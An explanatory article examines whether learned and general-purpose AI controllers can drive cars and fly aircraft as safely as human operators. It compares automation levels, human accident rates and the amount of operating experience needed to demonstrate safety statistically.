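# Can Learned General-Purpose AI Control Aircraft and Other Vehicles as Safely as People Do?

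## What would it mean for a learned AI to control a vehicle?

Vehicle automation is the use of machines to do some or all of the work of a driver or pilot. For most of its history, engineers have written the machine's rules by hand. Aircraft have had autopilots since the 1910s, and some airliners have been able to land automatically in fog since the 1960s. In machine learning, a computer instead adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples or score highly in practice runs. A learned controller is a control system whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from such training. Learned components already help drive taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Researchers have also begun to connect vehicles to general-purpose models, such as large language models that also take images, which are trained on broad data and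 can do many unrelated tasks.

Cars and aircraft can kill people when control fails, so the natural standard for a learned AI that controls them is the safety record of the drivers and pilots it would replace. A fair comparison must account for which parts of the job the AI does and whether a person is standing by to correct it.

### From sensing to steering

An automated car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction without signals, in a country that drives on the right. Cameras, radar and laser scanners deliver new readings many times a second. Perception software uses them to identify a van 60 metres away approaching at 50 km/h, a cyclist half hidden behind it, and a man at the kerb looking at his phone. Prediction software estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds. The van will reach the junction in a little over four seconds if it holds its speed,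 but its indicator is flashing and it may turn off first. Planning software chooses a manoeuvre, in this case waiting or going, and a path and speed for it. Actuation turns the plan into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The system then repeats these steps with new readings because the van has moved.

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines most of the terms used in automated driving, calls the work of driving a vehicle the "dynamic driving task". The task includes signaling the car's next move with lights, horn or gestures, which matters at junctions where people negotiate by eye contact. It excludes choosing the destination or departure time.

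The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a similar chain for an aircraft on approach in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Its example is a camera landing system for small aircraft from the company Daedalean. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current machine learning, finds the runway in an image from a camera on the nose. Conventional code crops the image, and the network works out the runway's geometry within the crop. Conventional code then computes the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths that estimate over time, and outputs how far the aircraft is to the side of the intended glide path, or above or below it. Other functions check the camera and signal when the pilot should abandon the landing. The neural network performs two of the 22 functions in EASA's breakdown.

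In the version that EASA analyses, the guidance then appears on a cockpit display, and the pilot decides what to do and moves the controls. EASA notes that connecting the same output to an autopilot would raise the system's classification and bring more severe failures into the analysis. The network could be identical in both cases, but with the autopilot connected, an error that a pilot could have disregarded on the display would move the aircraft.

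### Three kinds of system

Engineers design classical autopilot and autoland systems by hand. In a typical automatic landing, radio transmitters beside the runway mark out the correct path, a receiver measures the aircraft's deviation from it, and formulas chosen by engineers convert the deviation into movements of the control surfaces. Near the ground, a height measurement triggers the flare, the raising of the nose before touchdown. Engineers can trace each output to a rule, and each rule to a requirement. However, this kind of landing works only at runways where the transmitters have been installed.

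A learned controller trained for one kind of vehicle gets its behaviour from data about that vehicle's job. In supervised learning, developers give the model inputs paired with the right answers, such as camera frames and what a human driver did next, and a procedure adjusts the model to bring its answers closer to the right ones. In reinforcement learning, the model practises, usually in a simulator, and the procedure adjusts it according to rewards and penalties. Training normally stops before the system enters service, and EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models frozen by the time of approval. Such a controller can do its job very well but be useless at any other. If its training never included a police officer waving traffic through a red light, it may not respond sensibly to one.

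A general-purpose model given controls has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It may recognise the police officer, read a handwritten detour sign and recite an emergency checklist, without ever having trained to keep a vehicle on its path. One way to connect it to a vehicle is to feed it images and instrument readings and let it send commands such as "climb to 3,000 feet" to an ordinary autopilot. This hand-designed automation makes the fine corrections and keeps the aircraft upright, so any successful flight is partly due to the autopilot. Another way is to train the model further on recorded movements. This produces a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements of a vehicle or robot.

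The boundary between specialised and general systems is not sharp, because developers can train a general-purpose model on driving until it is in effect a specialised driving system. Even so, a driverless taxi's record is evidence about its own controller in the cities where it operates, and only weak evidence about a language model driving the same car.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

Learned systems also differ in how their stages are connected. In a modular design, each stage is a separate component whose output engineers can read, such as a list of objects, their predicted paths or the vehicle's planned path. Some modules may be learned and others hand-written, as in the Daedalean system. Engineers can test each module separately, and after a collision with a cyclist they can check whether perception missed him or planning gave him too little room. The weakness is that information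 can be lost between modules. An object list might record "pedestrian, 8 metres, stationary" but omit that he is looking at his phone, and no later module can recover that detail.

An end-to-end design trains the whole chain, from perception to control, towards a single objective. In its purest form, one network takes in camera images and outputs steering and speed. Training determines which information the network uses, so the angle of a pedestrian's head can influence braking if it was useful in the training examples. Engineers no longer have readable intermediate results, so they cannot set a requirement for perception and test it separately from planning.

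One compromise is to train all the modules together but keep an object list as an output for inspection. This helps only to the extent that the steering depends on the list. A network can list a cyclist correctly and still compute its steering without using any information about the cyclist.

### Acting in a closed loop

A controller works in a closed loop when each of its actions changes the input it receives next. Much testing is open-loop, meaning that engineers feed the model recorded data and compare its outputs with the right answers. Developers evaluated the Daedalean system partly in this way, by comparing its position estimates with satellite positioning and radio landing guidance. They did not connect it to an autopilot in the flight tests, so the tests measured how accurate its guidance was but not how an aircraft would behave if it followed that guidance without a pilot.

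The difference between open-loop and closed-loop results can be large. If a controller acts ten times a second and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad action at each step, an open-loop test lasting a minute, or 600 steps, will find 0.06 bad actions on average. In closed loop, the controller drives the car. If one bad action puts the car in a position unlike anything in the controller's training, from which it never recovers, the chance of going wrong during the minute is still about 6 percent, but on average about 300 steps remain when it happens, all of them bad. The expected number of bad actions is then about 18, or 300 times as many. In general, the expected number of bad actions grows in proportion to the length of the run in an open-loop test, but can grow with the square of the length in closed loop.

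That is the worst case. Real controllers recover from small errors if their training included recoveries. Recordings of competent driving contain few recoveries, because competent drivers seldom drift towards the kerb. Other people also react to what the vehicle does. If the car at the junction edges forward, the van may brake, and a recording in which the car stayed put cannot show what the van would have done.

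### Where the system is meant to work

A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which it is meant to work, such as places, weather, speeds and traffic. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* summarizes it as "when and where a feature is specifically designed to function." A car's domain might be dense motorway traffic, or the streets in a mapped part of one city. The Daedalean system's domain is hard-surface runways, in daylight and in weather clear enough to fly by eye.

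The operating domain mainly limits how hand-designed automation is used, but for a learned controller it also determines what data developers must collect, since the examples have to cover the domain. EASA therefore asks for a more detailed description of the domain for the learned component. For the landing system, this description adds the brightness and contrast of the image to altitude, distance and weather. Conditions can also interact. A wet runway and a low sun may each be acceptable alone, but together they may cause unacceptable glare.

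A vehicle's surroundings are structured to the extent that somebody has arranged them in advance. A large airport has surveyed runways, radio guidance and controllers who keep aircraft apart, and a motorway has one direction of travel and no pedestrians. A junction without signals is less structured, because who goes first depends on what strangers choose to do. A pilot whose engine has failed must pick a field that nobody has inspected and that may contain wires or cattle, so an aircraft can go from structured to unstructured surroundings within a minute.

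No list of conditions can cover everything a vehicle may encounter in unstructured surroundings. A vehicle can stay inside its stated domain and still suffer distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. For example, a vehicle limited to city streets in dry weather would still be inside its domain on a street that a film crew had covered with artificial snow.

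### Who is responsible at each level

Two scales describe how people and machines divide the work. The one for road vehicles comes from SAE's standard J3016. Its current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), reworded the short descriptions of the levels of automation.

| SAE level | What the system does while engaged | What the person must do |
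|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; momentary help such as emergency braking does not count | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and supervise continually |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 3 | Drives, under defined conditions | Take over after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives, under defined conditions, and deals with its own failures | Nothing, for safety's sake |
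| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3, when they no longer have to supervise continually. At Level 3 the person may look away but must take back control when alerted, perhaps with only a few seconds to prepare. Level 4 removes that duty. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses the driverless taxis of the American company Waymo as the standard example of Level 4.

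SAE assigns these roles based on the system's design rather than what people actually do, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 4 in a car park. The level doesn't measure quality, so a bad Level 4 system is still Level 4. SAE states that the document is not a safety standard.

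EASA's scale is based on who has authority to decide. The agency's 2024 paper set out Levels 1 to 3, and its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) describes a scale that starts at Level 0.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | The AI has no direct contact with the user |
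| 1A, 1B | Improves the user's information (1A) or helps the user choose (1B) | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Shares tasks and decisions, as a virtual co-pilot might | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to override after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None; no user takes part |

The 2024 scale applies only to systems that contain machine learning. A classical autoland system therefore has no EASA AI level, even though it can land an airliner. The Daedalean display is at Level 1A, although it does not move any of the aircraft's controls. EASA gives each system the highest level that its capabilities reach, and unlike an SAE level, this level does not change during a journey.

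Up to Level 2, the human user remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3, authority passes to the machine, and accountability is unsettled. EASA says authorities should ask applicants "who remains responsible" for a decision under advanced automation. It adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the role must be one a person can perform, with suitable training, alerts and means of override.

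### Why a supervised record says little about the system alone

Developers usually test an automated vehicle with a safety driver or safety pilot, a person aboard who watches the vehicle and can take over. The resulting accident record therefore reflects the performance of the system and the person together. Suppose a system makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 10,000 miles, and its safety driver catches 99 in 100 of these mistakes. Together they crash once every million miles. A better system makes such a mistake once every 100,000 miles, but its bored safety driver catches only nine in ten, so they also crash once every million miles. Without safety drivers, the first system would crash ten times as often as the second.

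The number of times a safety driver takes over is an unreliable measure of how safely the system drives. Drivers take over when they are worried, so nobody sees what the system would have done, and nervous drivers take over more often than trusting ones. J3016 also treats the response to a failure, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, as a separate function from driving, and a system that can do one can't necessarily do the other. If the safety driver always handles failures, supervised driving doesn't test whether the system can respond on its own, as it will later need to.

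Rider-only miles, driven with no human driver in the vehicle, provide cleaner evidence, though they may still involve remote assistance from a person outside. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains that the 2021 standard distinguishes giving a stuck vehicle information or advice from taking over its steering and braking remotely. A record that depends on remote steering again reflects the combined performance of the AI and a person.

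Three separate questions therefore apply to any learned controller: whether it can do the task, whether it is as safe as a person, and whether anyone can show that it is. One unassisted landing is enough to show that a controller can land under the conditions of that landing. Whether it is as safe as a person depends on how often it fails over a great many trips, compared with the human baseline, the accident rate of human operators under comparable conditions. A controller could be safer than the average pilot before anyone has the operating experience, tests or arguments to show it, and a regulator can act only on what someone has shown.

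## How safe are human drivers and pilots?

Human accident rates differ greatly between kinds of vehicle. Airline crews have a fatal accident about once in 13 million flight hours, US motorists about once in 3 million hours of driving, and US general aviation pilots, many of whom fly small aircraft privately, about once in 175,000 hours. An AI controller could therefore be safer than the average general aviation pilot and still be far more dangerous than the average motorist or an airline crew.

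### The official rates

Road traffic in the United States killed an estimated 36,640 people in 2025, including pedestrians and cyclists, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, the second-lowest rate since records began in 1975. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026. Comparing this with the full-year rate for 2025 may overstate the improvement, because the rate tends to be lower in the first half of a year than in the second. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05.

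Airlines count accidents per flight because most of the danger is around takeoff and landing. Worldwide, they had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026). The number of fatal accidents varies a lot from year to year. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists eight in 38.7 million flights in 2025, but only one in 2023.

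Safety figures also depend on which accidents are counted. IATA counts 394 people killed aboard airliners in 2025, while Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 67 aboard large jets. Most of the difference comes from Air India 171, which crashed after takeoff from Ahmedabad and killed 241 of the people aboard. Boeing excluded it because the international group that classifies accidents had listed it as "unknown or undetermined". Flight Safety Foundation reports that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, calculated 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures for 2025, about half the rate that IATA's counts imply.

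General aviation is civil flying outside the airlines, from weekend trips in two-seaters to business jets. In the US, it had 0.57 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, the latest year with complete data, according to AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026). A provisional estimate for fiscal 2026 is 0.52, according to *FlySafe Flyer* (2026), a newsletter from GAJSC, a joint government and industry committee.

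These rates are uncertain because nobody records the hours that private aircraft fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates those hours from a survey of operators, and in 2012 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, judged the data too weak for "a confident assessment of general aviation safety". The number of accidents is also uncertain. FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates 195 fatal accidents and a rate of 0.68 for fiscal 2024, while the AOPA institute counts 164 accidents for the calendar year. The fiscal year starts three months earlier, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two bodies probably count different flights.

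Helicopter pilots often work near the ground and away from airports. US civil helicopters had 0.44 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2024, a record low, according to HeliHub's *US helicopter industry enjoys record safe year in 2024* (2025). The rate varies widely by type of work. For 2021–2025, the US Helicopter Safety Team's (USHST) *Monthly Safety Report* (2026) gives a rate of 0.37 for charter flights and 1.38 for agricultural flying such as crop spraying. USHST's *Monthly Safety Report* (2024) shows only 12 fatal accidents for the whole US helicopter fleet in 2024, in roughly 3 million hours, so one or two accidents can shift the rate for a single type of work.

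### Converting to fatal accidents per hour

Comparing these activities requires a common unit, and operating hours suit a controller because they measure how long it is in charge.

Converting road deaths per mile to deaths per hour requires an average speed. US drivers travel 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes on an average day, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), an average of 30.9 mph. At that speed, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles equals 0.34 deaths per million hours. A fatal crash kills about 1.1 people on average, so there are about 0.31 fatal crashes per million hours of driving.

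Converting the airline accident rate from flights to hours requires an average flight time. Boeing records 78.3 million flight hours and 33.1 million departures for large jets in 2025, or 2.37 hours per flight. At that average, IATA's figure of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights equals one per 13.3 million hours. IATA's figure also covers turboprops, which tend to fly shorter routes, so the true interval is probably a little shorter. As a rough check, Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports an official figure of one fatal accident per 16.3 million flight hours for US airlines in the years after 2001.

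General aviation and helicopter rates are already hourly and only need multiplying by ten.

| Activity | Official rate | Fatal accidents per million operating hours | Hours per fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, worldwide, 2021–2025 | 1 fatal accident per 5.6 million flights | 0.075 | 13.3 million |
| US road traffic, 2025 | 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | 0.31 | 3.2 million |
| US charter helicopters, 2021–2025 | 0.37 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 3.7 | 270,000 |
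| US helicopters, all civil, 2024 | 0.44 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 4.4 | 230,000 |
| US general aviation, 2024 | 0.57 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 5.7 | 175,000 |
| US agricultural helicopters, 2021–2025 | 1.38 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 13.8 | 72,000 |

By this measure, general aviation is about 18 times as dangerous as driving and 76 times as dangerous as airline flying. Agricultural helicopter flying is more than 180 times as dangerous as airline flying. The world's airlines flew roughly 92 million hours in 2025 and had eight fatal accidents. They would have had about 28 at the fatal accident rate of US motorists and about 520 at the general aviation rate.

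The ranking depends partly on the unit of measurement. The average US car trip is 12.7 miles, so there is about one road death per 7 million trips. Driving therefore has slightly fewer fatal accidents per trip than airline flying, although the average flight is many times longer. Counting deaths instead of accidents also changes the order. Airliners had about 2.4 deaths on board per million flight hours in 2021–2025, seven times the road figure, because one crash can kill hundreds of people. An individual passenger is still much safer in an airliner, but a controller fault puts far more people at risk in an airliner than in a car.

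### What the rates measure

An accident rate reflects the whole operation, not only the person at the controls. Airline pilots fly well-maintained aircraft between surveyed runways, while air traffic controllers separate them from other traffic and a colleague checks their work. Where some of that support is missing, the record is worse. IATA publishes a "fatality risk", roughly the number of accidents without survivors, per million flights, that would account for all the deaths. In 2021–2025 it was 0.01 for European airlines and 1.83 for African ones. It was also about 19 times as high for turboprops as for jets.

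General aviation contains a similar divide. According to GAO, corporate flying accounted for about 14 percent of hours but only 1 percent of fatal accidents, so its fatal accident rate was about one-sixteenth that of other general aviation. Corporate aircraft usually have professional crews and better equipment.

Loss of control in flight accounted for 44 percent of deaths in fixed-wing general aviation from 2016 to 2025 (Walsh, 2026, *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows*). AIN reports that fuel management contributed to 106 accidents involving noncommercial aeroplanes in 2024, 10 of them fatal. Weather contributed to only 23, but 14 of those were fatal, and the most common type began when a pilot flying by eye entered cloud. Landing accidents were far more common, at 332, but only five were fatal. A machine could therefore have fewer fatal accidents than private pilots without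 landing any better, if it did not take off with too little fuel or fly into cloud it could not handle.

A fair test of a learned controller has to hold the rest of the operation constant. An airline that replaced its pilots with software would still have the same maintenance, runways and air traffic control, so the safety they provide shouldn't be credited to the software.

### Which human should a machine match?

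The US road rate averages over everyone who drives, including people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. According to NHTSA, about 30 percent of US road deaths occur in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more. Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists* reports that young, unbelted and impaired drivers are over-represented in fatal speeding crashes.

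Suppose drunk drivers cover 2 percent of all miles and their crashes account for 30 percent of deaths. The other 98 percent of miles then have a rate of 0.79 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.10 for all driving. A machine that matched the overall average would have a death rate 40 percent higher than the sober driving it replaced.

The average driver is a suitable baseline for the public health question of whether machines would reduce total deaths. If machines took over a random sample of all driving, deaths would fall as soon as they were safer than the average driver. But the trips they take over are not a random sample. A robotaxi might replace a professional taxi driver on one trip and a drunk owner's drive home on the next. It also works in a city whose roads differ from the national mix, which is why researchers compare robotaxis with local crash rates. A careful driver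 already has a lower risk than average, so switching to a machine that only matched the average would raise that driver's risk.

A stricter baseline is the careful and competent driver, the standard in British law on automated vehicles. This is closer to what most people expect when a stranger drives them. However, crash databases do not identify such drivers, and nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their accident rate can't be calculated from official figures.

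Waymo's researchers have instead modelled an idealised driver called NIEON, who is non-impaired and whose eyes are always on the conflict, the developing situation that could end in a collision. Engström and colleagues described the model's core in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022). The model driver has expectations about other road users, for example that a van at a side road will wait. When the van starts to pull out, evidence against that expectation builds up, and the driver responds after a delay fitted to recordings of real drivers. A second part of the model determines how hard the driver brakes or swerves. NIEON therefore has human reaction times but never looks at a phone or falls asleep.

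No real person drives like this all the time, so NIEON is a harder standard than the average driver, but it isn't perfect. In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, put the model into simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 62.5 percent of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent. In the remaining crashes, even a constantly attentive driver would have responded too late. The model also covers only the response to a conflict, so it doesn't measure how well a driver avoids conflicts in the first place, for example by slowing down beside a parked ice cream van.

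In aviation, which pilots to compare an AI with depends on who would otherwise have flown the aircraft. The owner of a self-flying four-seater might reasonably compare it with private pilots. A passenger who buys a ticket for an air taxi would otherwise have travelled with a commercial pilot, and might well expect the safety of an airline.

### Does human error cause 94 percent of crashes?

*Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2015), a report from NHTSA, covers 5,470 US crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. They attributed that reason to a driver in an estimated 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment in 2 percent. It was unknown in the rest. Advocates of automated driving have often used this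 figure to claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes, with the implication that machines could prevent nearly all of them.

In the report, Singh warns against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of blame. Suppose a driver glances at a satnav and hits a car pulling out of a badly placed junction, on a road where a hedge blocks the view and the speed limit is 60 mph. The critical reason is the driver's inattention. A roundabout, a trimmed hedge or a lower limit might also have prevented the crash, but the method records only one reason. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, publicly asked the Department of Transportation to stop using the figure because it drew attention away from roads, vehicles and speed limits.

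Most of the crashes in the survey probably would not have happened if the driver had acted differently, but a machine would not necessarily have avoided them. In 2020, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested whether it would by sorting the errors in crashes from the same survey. Failures to notice something accounted for about 24 percent of the crashes, and incapacity, such as drunkenness or sleep, for about 10 percent. Better sensors and constant alertness address these errors most directly. Many of the other errors involved choices, such as driving too fast for the conditions or leaving too small a gap. A machine will avoid those only if its designers make it more cautious than its passengers may like.

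A machine can also make mistakes that people would not, such as braking hard for a shadow. Nobody has built an error-free machine, but subtracting human errors from the accident record assumes that the machine replacing people would make no errors of its own.

The same caution applies to the finding that about 70 percent of US general aviation accidents have pilot-related causes. Both figures come from samples of accidents, which leave out the occasions when a driver or pilot prevented one.

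### The accidents that people prevent

Few organisations record the accidents that people avoid. On the road, the best evidence comes from studies that put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which Virginia Tech researchers published in 2006, participants drove about 2 million miles. They had 82 crashes, most of them minor, and 761 near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision. Human drivers caused many of the emergencies they escaped, but a machine that shares the road with people will still have to handle those that others cause.

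Airlines have better records because trained observers sometimes ride in the cockpit on normal flights and write down what goes wrong. In 2013, a joint FAA and industry working group found from these observations that crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of flights. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook et al., NASA, 2019) applies that rate to ten years of jet flights worldwide, which implies that crews managed a malfunction on about 49 million flights. If 80 percent of the accidents in that period, or about 310, were due to human error, pilots successfully handled about 157,000 malfunctions for each such accident.

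That ratio overstates the number of accidents that pilots prevented. Many malfunctions are trivial, like a failed reading light or a faulty sensor with two working spares, and hand-designed automation handles some of the serious ones. But even if only one malfunction in 1,000 would have ended in an accident without a crew, pilots prevented about 49,000 accidents while contributing to 310. An automated replacement that made none of the pilots' errors would still contribute to more accidents than they did if it turned one malfunction in 100,000 into a crash.

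Pilots sometimes face failures for which there is no procedure. In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The crew lost every normal means of steering the aircraft, and no checklist covered this failure because the designers had considered it so unlikely. With help from an off-duty instructor who was travelling as a passenger, the crew steered by adding power on one side and reducing it on the other. They reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft broke up on landing, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. Investigators later had other pilots attempt the landing in a simulator and concluded that crews could not train for it.

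United 232 is a single case, chosen because it is famous, and other crews have crashed aircraft that were working normally. Automation also saves people from their own errors, as when a terrain warning stops a crew from flying into a hillside. No one has a complete count of how often pilots save aircraft or how often they endanger them, so their net effect on safety remains uncertain.

Manufacturers have proposed that one airline pilot could stay at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, which would let two pilots fly some long routes that now need three or four. EASA commissioned a study of the idea and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that the arrangement was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Their concerns included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming ill, errors that no colleague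 is there to catch, and a resting pilot taking over in an emergency while still groggy.

The study found a lack of evidence that flights with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flights with two, but it did not show that they would crash more often. Still, the second pilot may matter a great deal when the other falls ill. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in 2016 that a pilot became incapacitated on about one in 34,000 flights by larger airliners, most often because of a stomach illness. Many of those pilots could probably have landed if necessary. But incapacitation is more than 160 times as common as fatal accidents on the world's airlines, so if even one case in 100 led to a crash on a flight with a lone pilot, the fatal accident rate would more than double. Software that replaced the second pilot would need to land the airliner safely nearly every time the remaining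 pilot became incapacitated.

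## How much operating experience would prove that a machine is as safe?

Fatal accidents are so rare that a machine much more dangerous than a person could run for a long time without one. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a machine is at least as safe as US motorists takes about 275 million miles without a death. Showing that it meets the target for a catastrophic failure in an airliner takes about 3 billion flight hours without one. Developers need less experience if they have other evidence that the machine is safe, but the conclusion then depends on the quality of that evidence. A software update can also make much of the old experience irrelevant.

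### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has fatal accidents at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and one accident doesn't change the chance of another. Accidents then follow a Poisson process, and the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). That chance is 37 percent if the machine would average one fatal accident over that distance, and 5 percent if it would average three.

If a machine has an average of λ fatal accidents per mile, its chance of travelling n miles without one is e^(−λn). After n miles without a fatal accident, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that makes this chance 0.05. That gives λn = ln 20 = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. A machine with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of travelling that far without a fatal accident. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the machine is safe enough.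 If 100 companies each tested a machine whose rate was exactly at the bound, about five would still complete n miles without a fatal accident.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

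By the same method, one death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A machine exactly as safe as human drivers would also probably fail at the first attempt, because it would have three deaths on average in 275 million miles and only a 5 percent chance of having none. That chance is 22 percent for a machine twice as safe and 74 percent for one ten times as safe.

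The rule also assumes that future miles will resemble past ones. A clean record in dry weather is weak evidence of safety in snow. Cars that run the same software can also share its faults. If all of them would misjudge ice, a million miles of cautious driving before the first icy morning is much weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

### Showing that a machine is slightly safer

Showing that machines are modestly safer than human drivers is much harder than showing that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and the machines about nine. Random variation of about three deaths in either direction would hide that difference.

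The gap between the two counts grows in proportion to the distance, while random variation grows only with the square root of the distance. At 5 billion miles, the expected counts are 54 and 43, and the gap is just large enough for 95 percent confidence. The fleet still has only a 50 percent chance of passing at that distance, because its count is about as likely to fall above its average as below. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the fleet of 100 cars. A 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles to show, while a halved death rate would take only one to two billion.

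The assumed fleet of 100 cars is now out of date, since Waymo alone runs far more. A fleet of 5,000 robotaxis that each covered 50,000 miles a year would drive 275 million miles in 13 months but would take 45 years to reach 11 billion.

The death rate for human drivers can also change during such a long test. Kalra and Paddock point out that the US rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. The rate in 2025 was almost the same as in 2013, but another fall like the earlier one would exceed the 20 percent difference the test was meant to detect.

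### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe want a catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A failure condition is catastrophic if it is expected to cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. The world's airlines flew about 92 million hours in 2025, so they would need about 33 years to fly 3 billion.

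The target is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a system that met the target would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many systems that could fail catastrophically.

Showing that a machine matches the record of human pilots takes much less experience than showing that it meets the certification target. The table shows how much experience the 3/n rule requires for the accident rates of human operators and for the certification target.

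| Benchmark | Hours per fatal accident or failure | Hours needed without one | Time for 100 vehicles running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US general aviation, 2024 | 175,000 | 525,000 | 7 months |
| US road traffic, 2025 | 3.2 million | 9.6 million | 11 years |
| Airlines, worldwide, 2021–2025 | 13.3 million | 40 million | 46 years |
| Certification target for one catastrophic failure condition | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

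A developer could therefore show through flight experience alone that a machine is as safe as the average general aviation pilot, if the machine flew the same mix of trips. The same amount of flying would give airline passengers almost no assurance, because it could only rule out a fatal accident rate more than about 76 times that of today's airlines.

### Why cleverer testing does not close the gap

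Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could reach such low failure rates with less testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, starts with a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies of it would wait 114 years on average to see a failure.

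Engineers could try to shorten testing by fixing each fault as it appears, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program went from failing on 98 percent of inputs to failing on 0.08 percent as engineers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the required rate after engineers removed 23 bugs, but the later bugs cause failures so rarely that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. This estimate also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

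Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. Joint failures are also hard to rule out by testing, because two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably not do so during a century of continuous testing. Engineers who then assumed independence could believe the system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

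Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by estimating future reliability from a failure-free record. Someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours. That person would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more. They also considered relying on a development method that had succeeded in every earlier project. After n such successes, and with no other knowledge, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in 12, which is far too high for an airliner.

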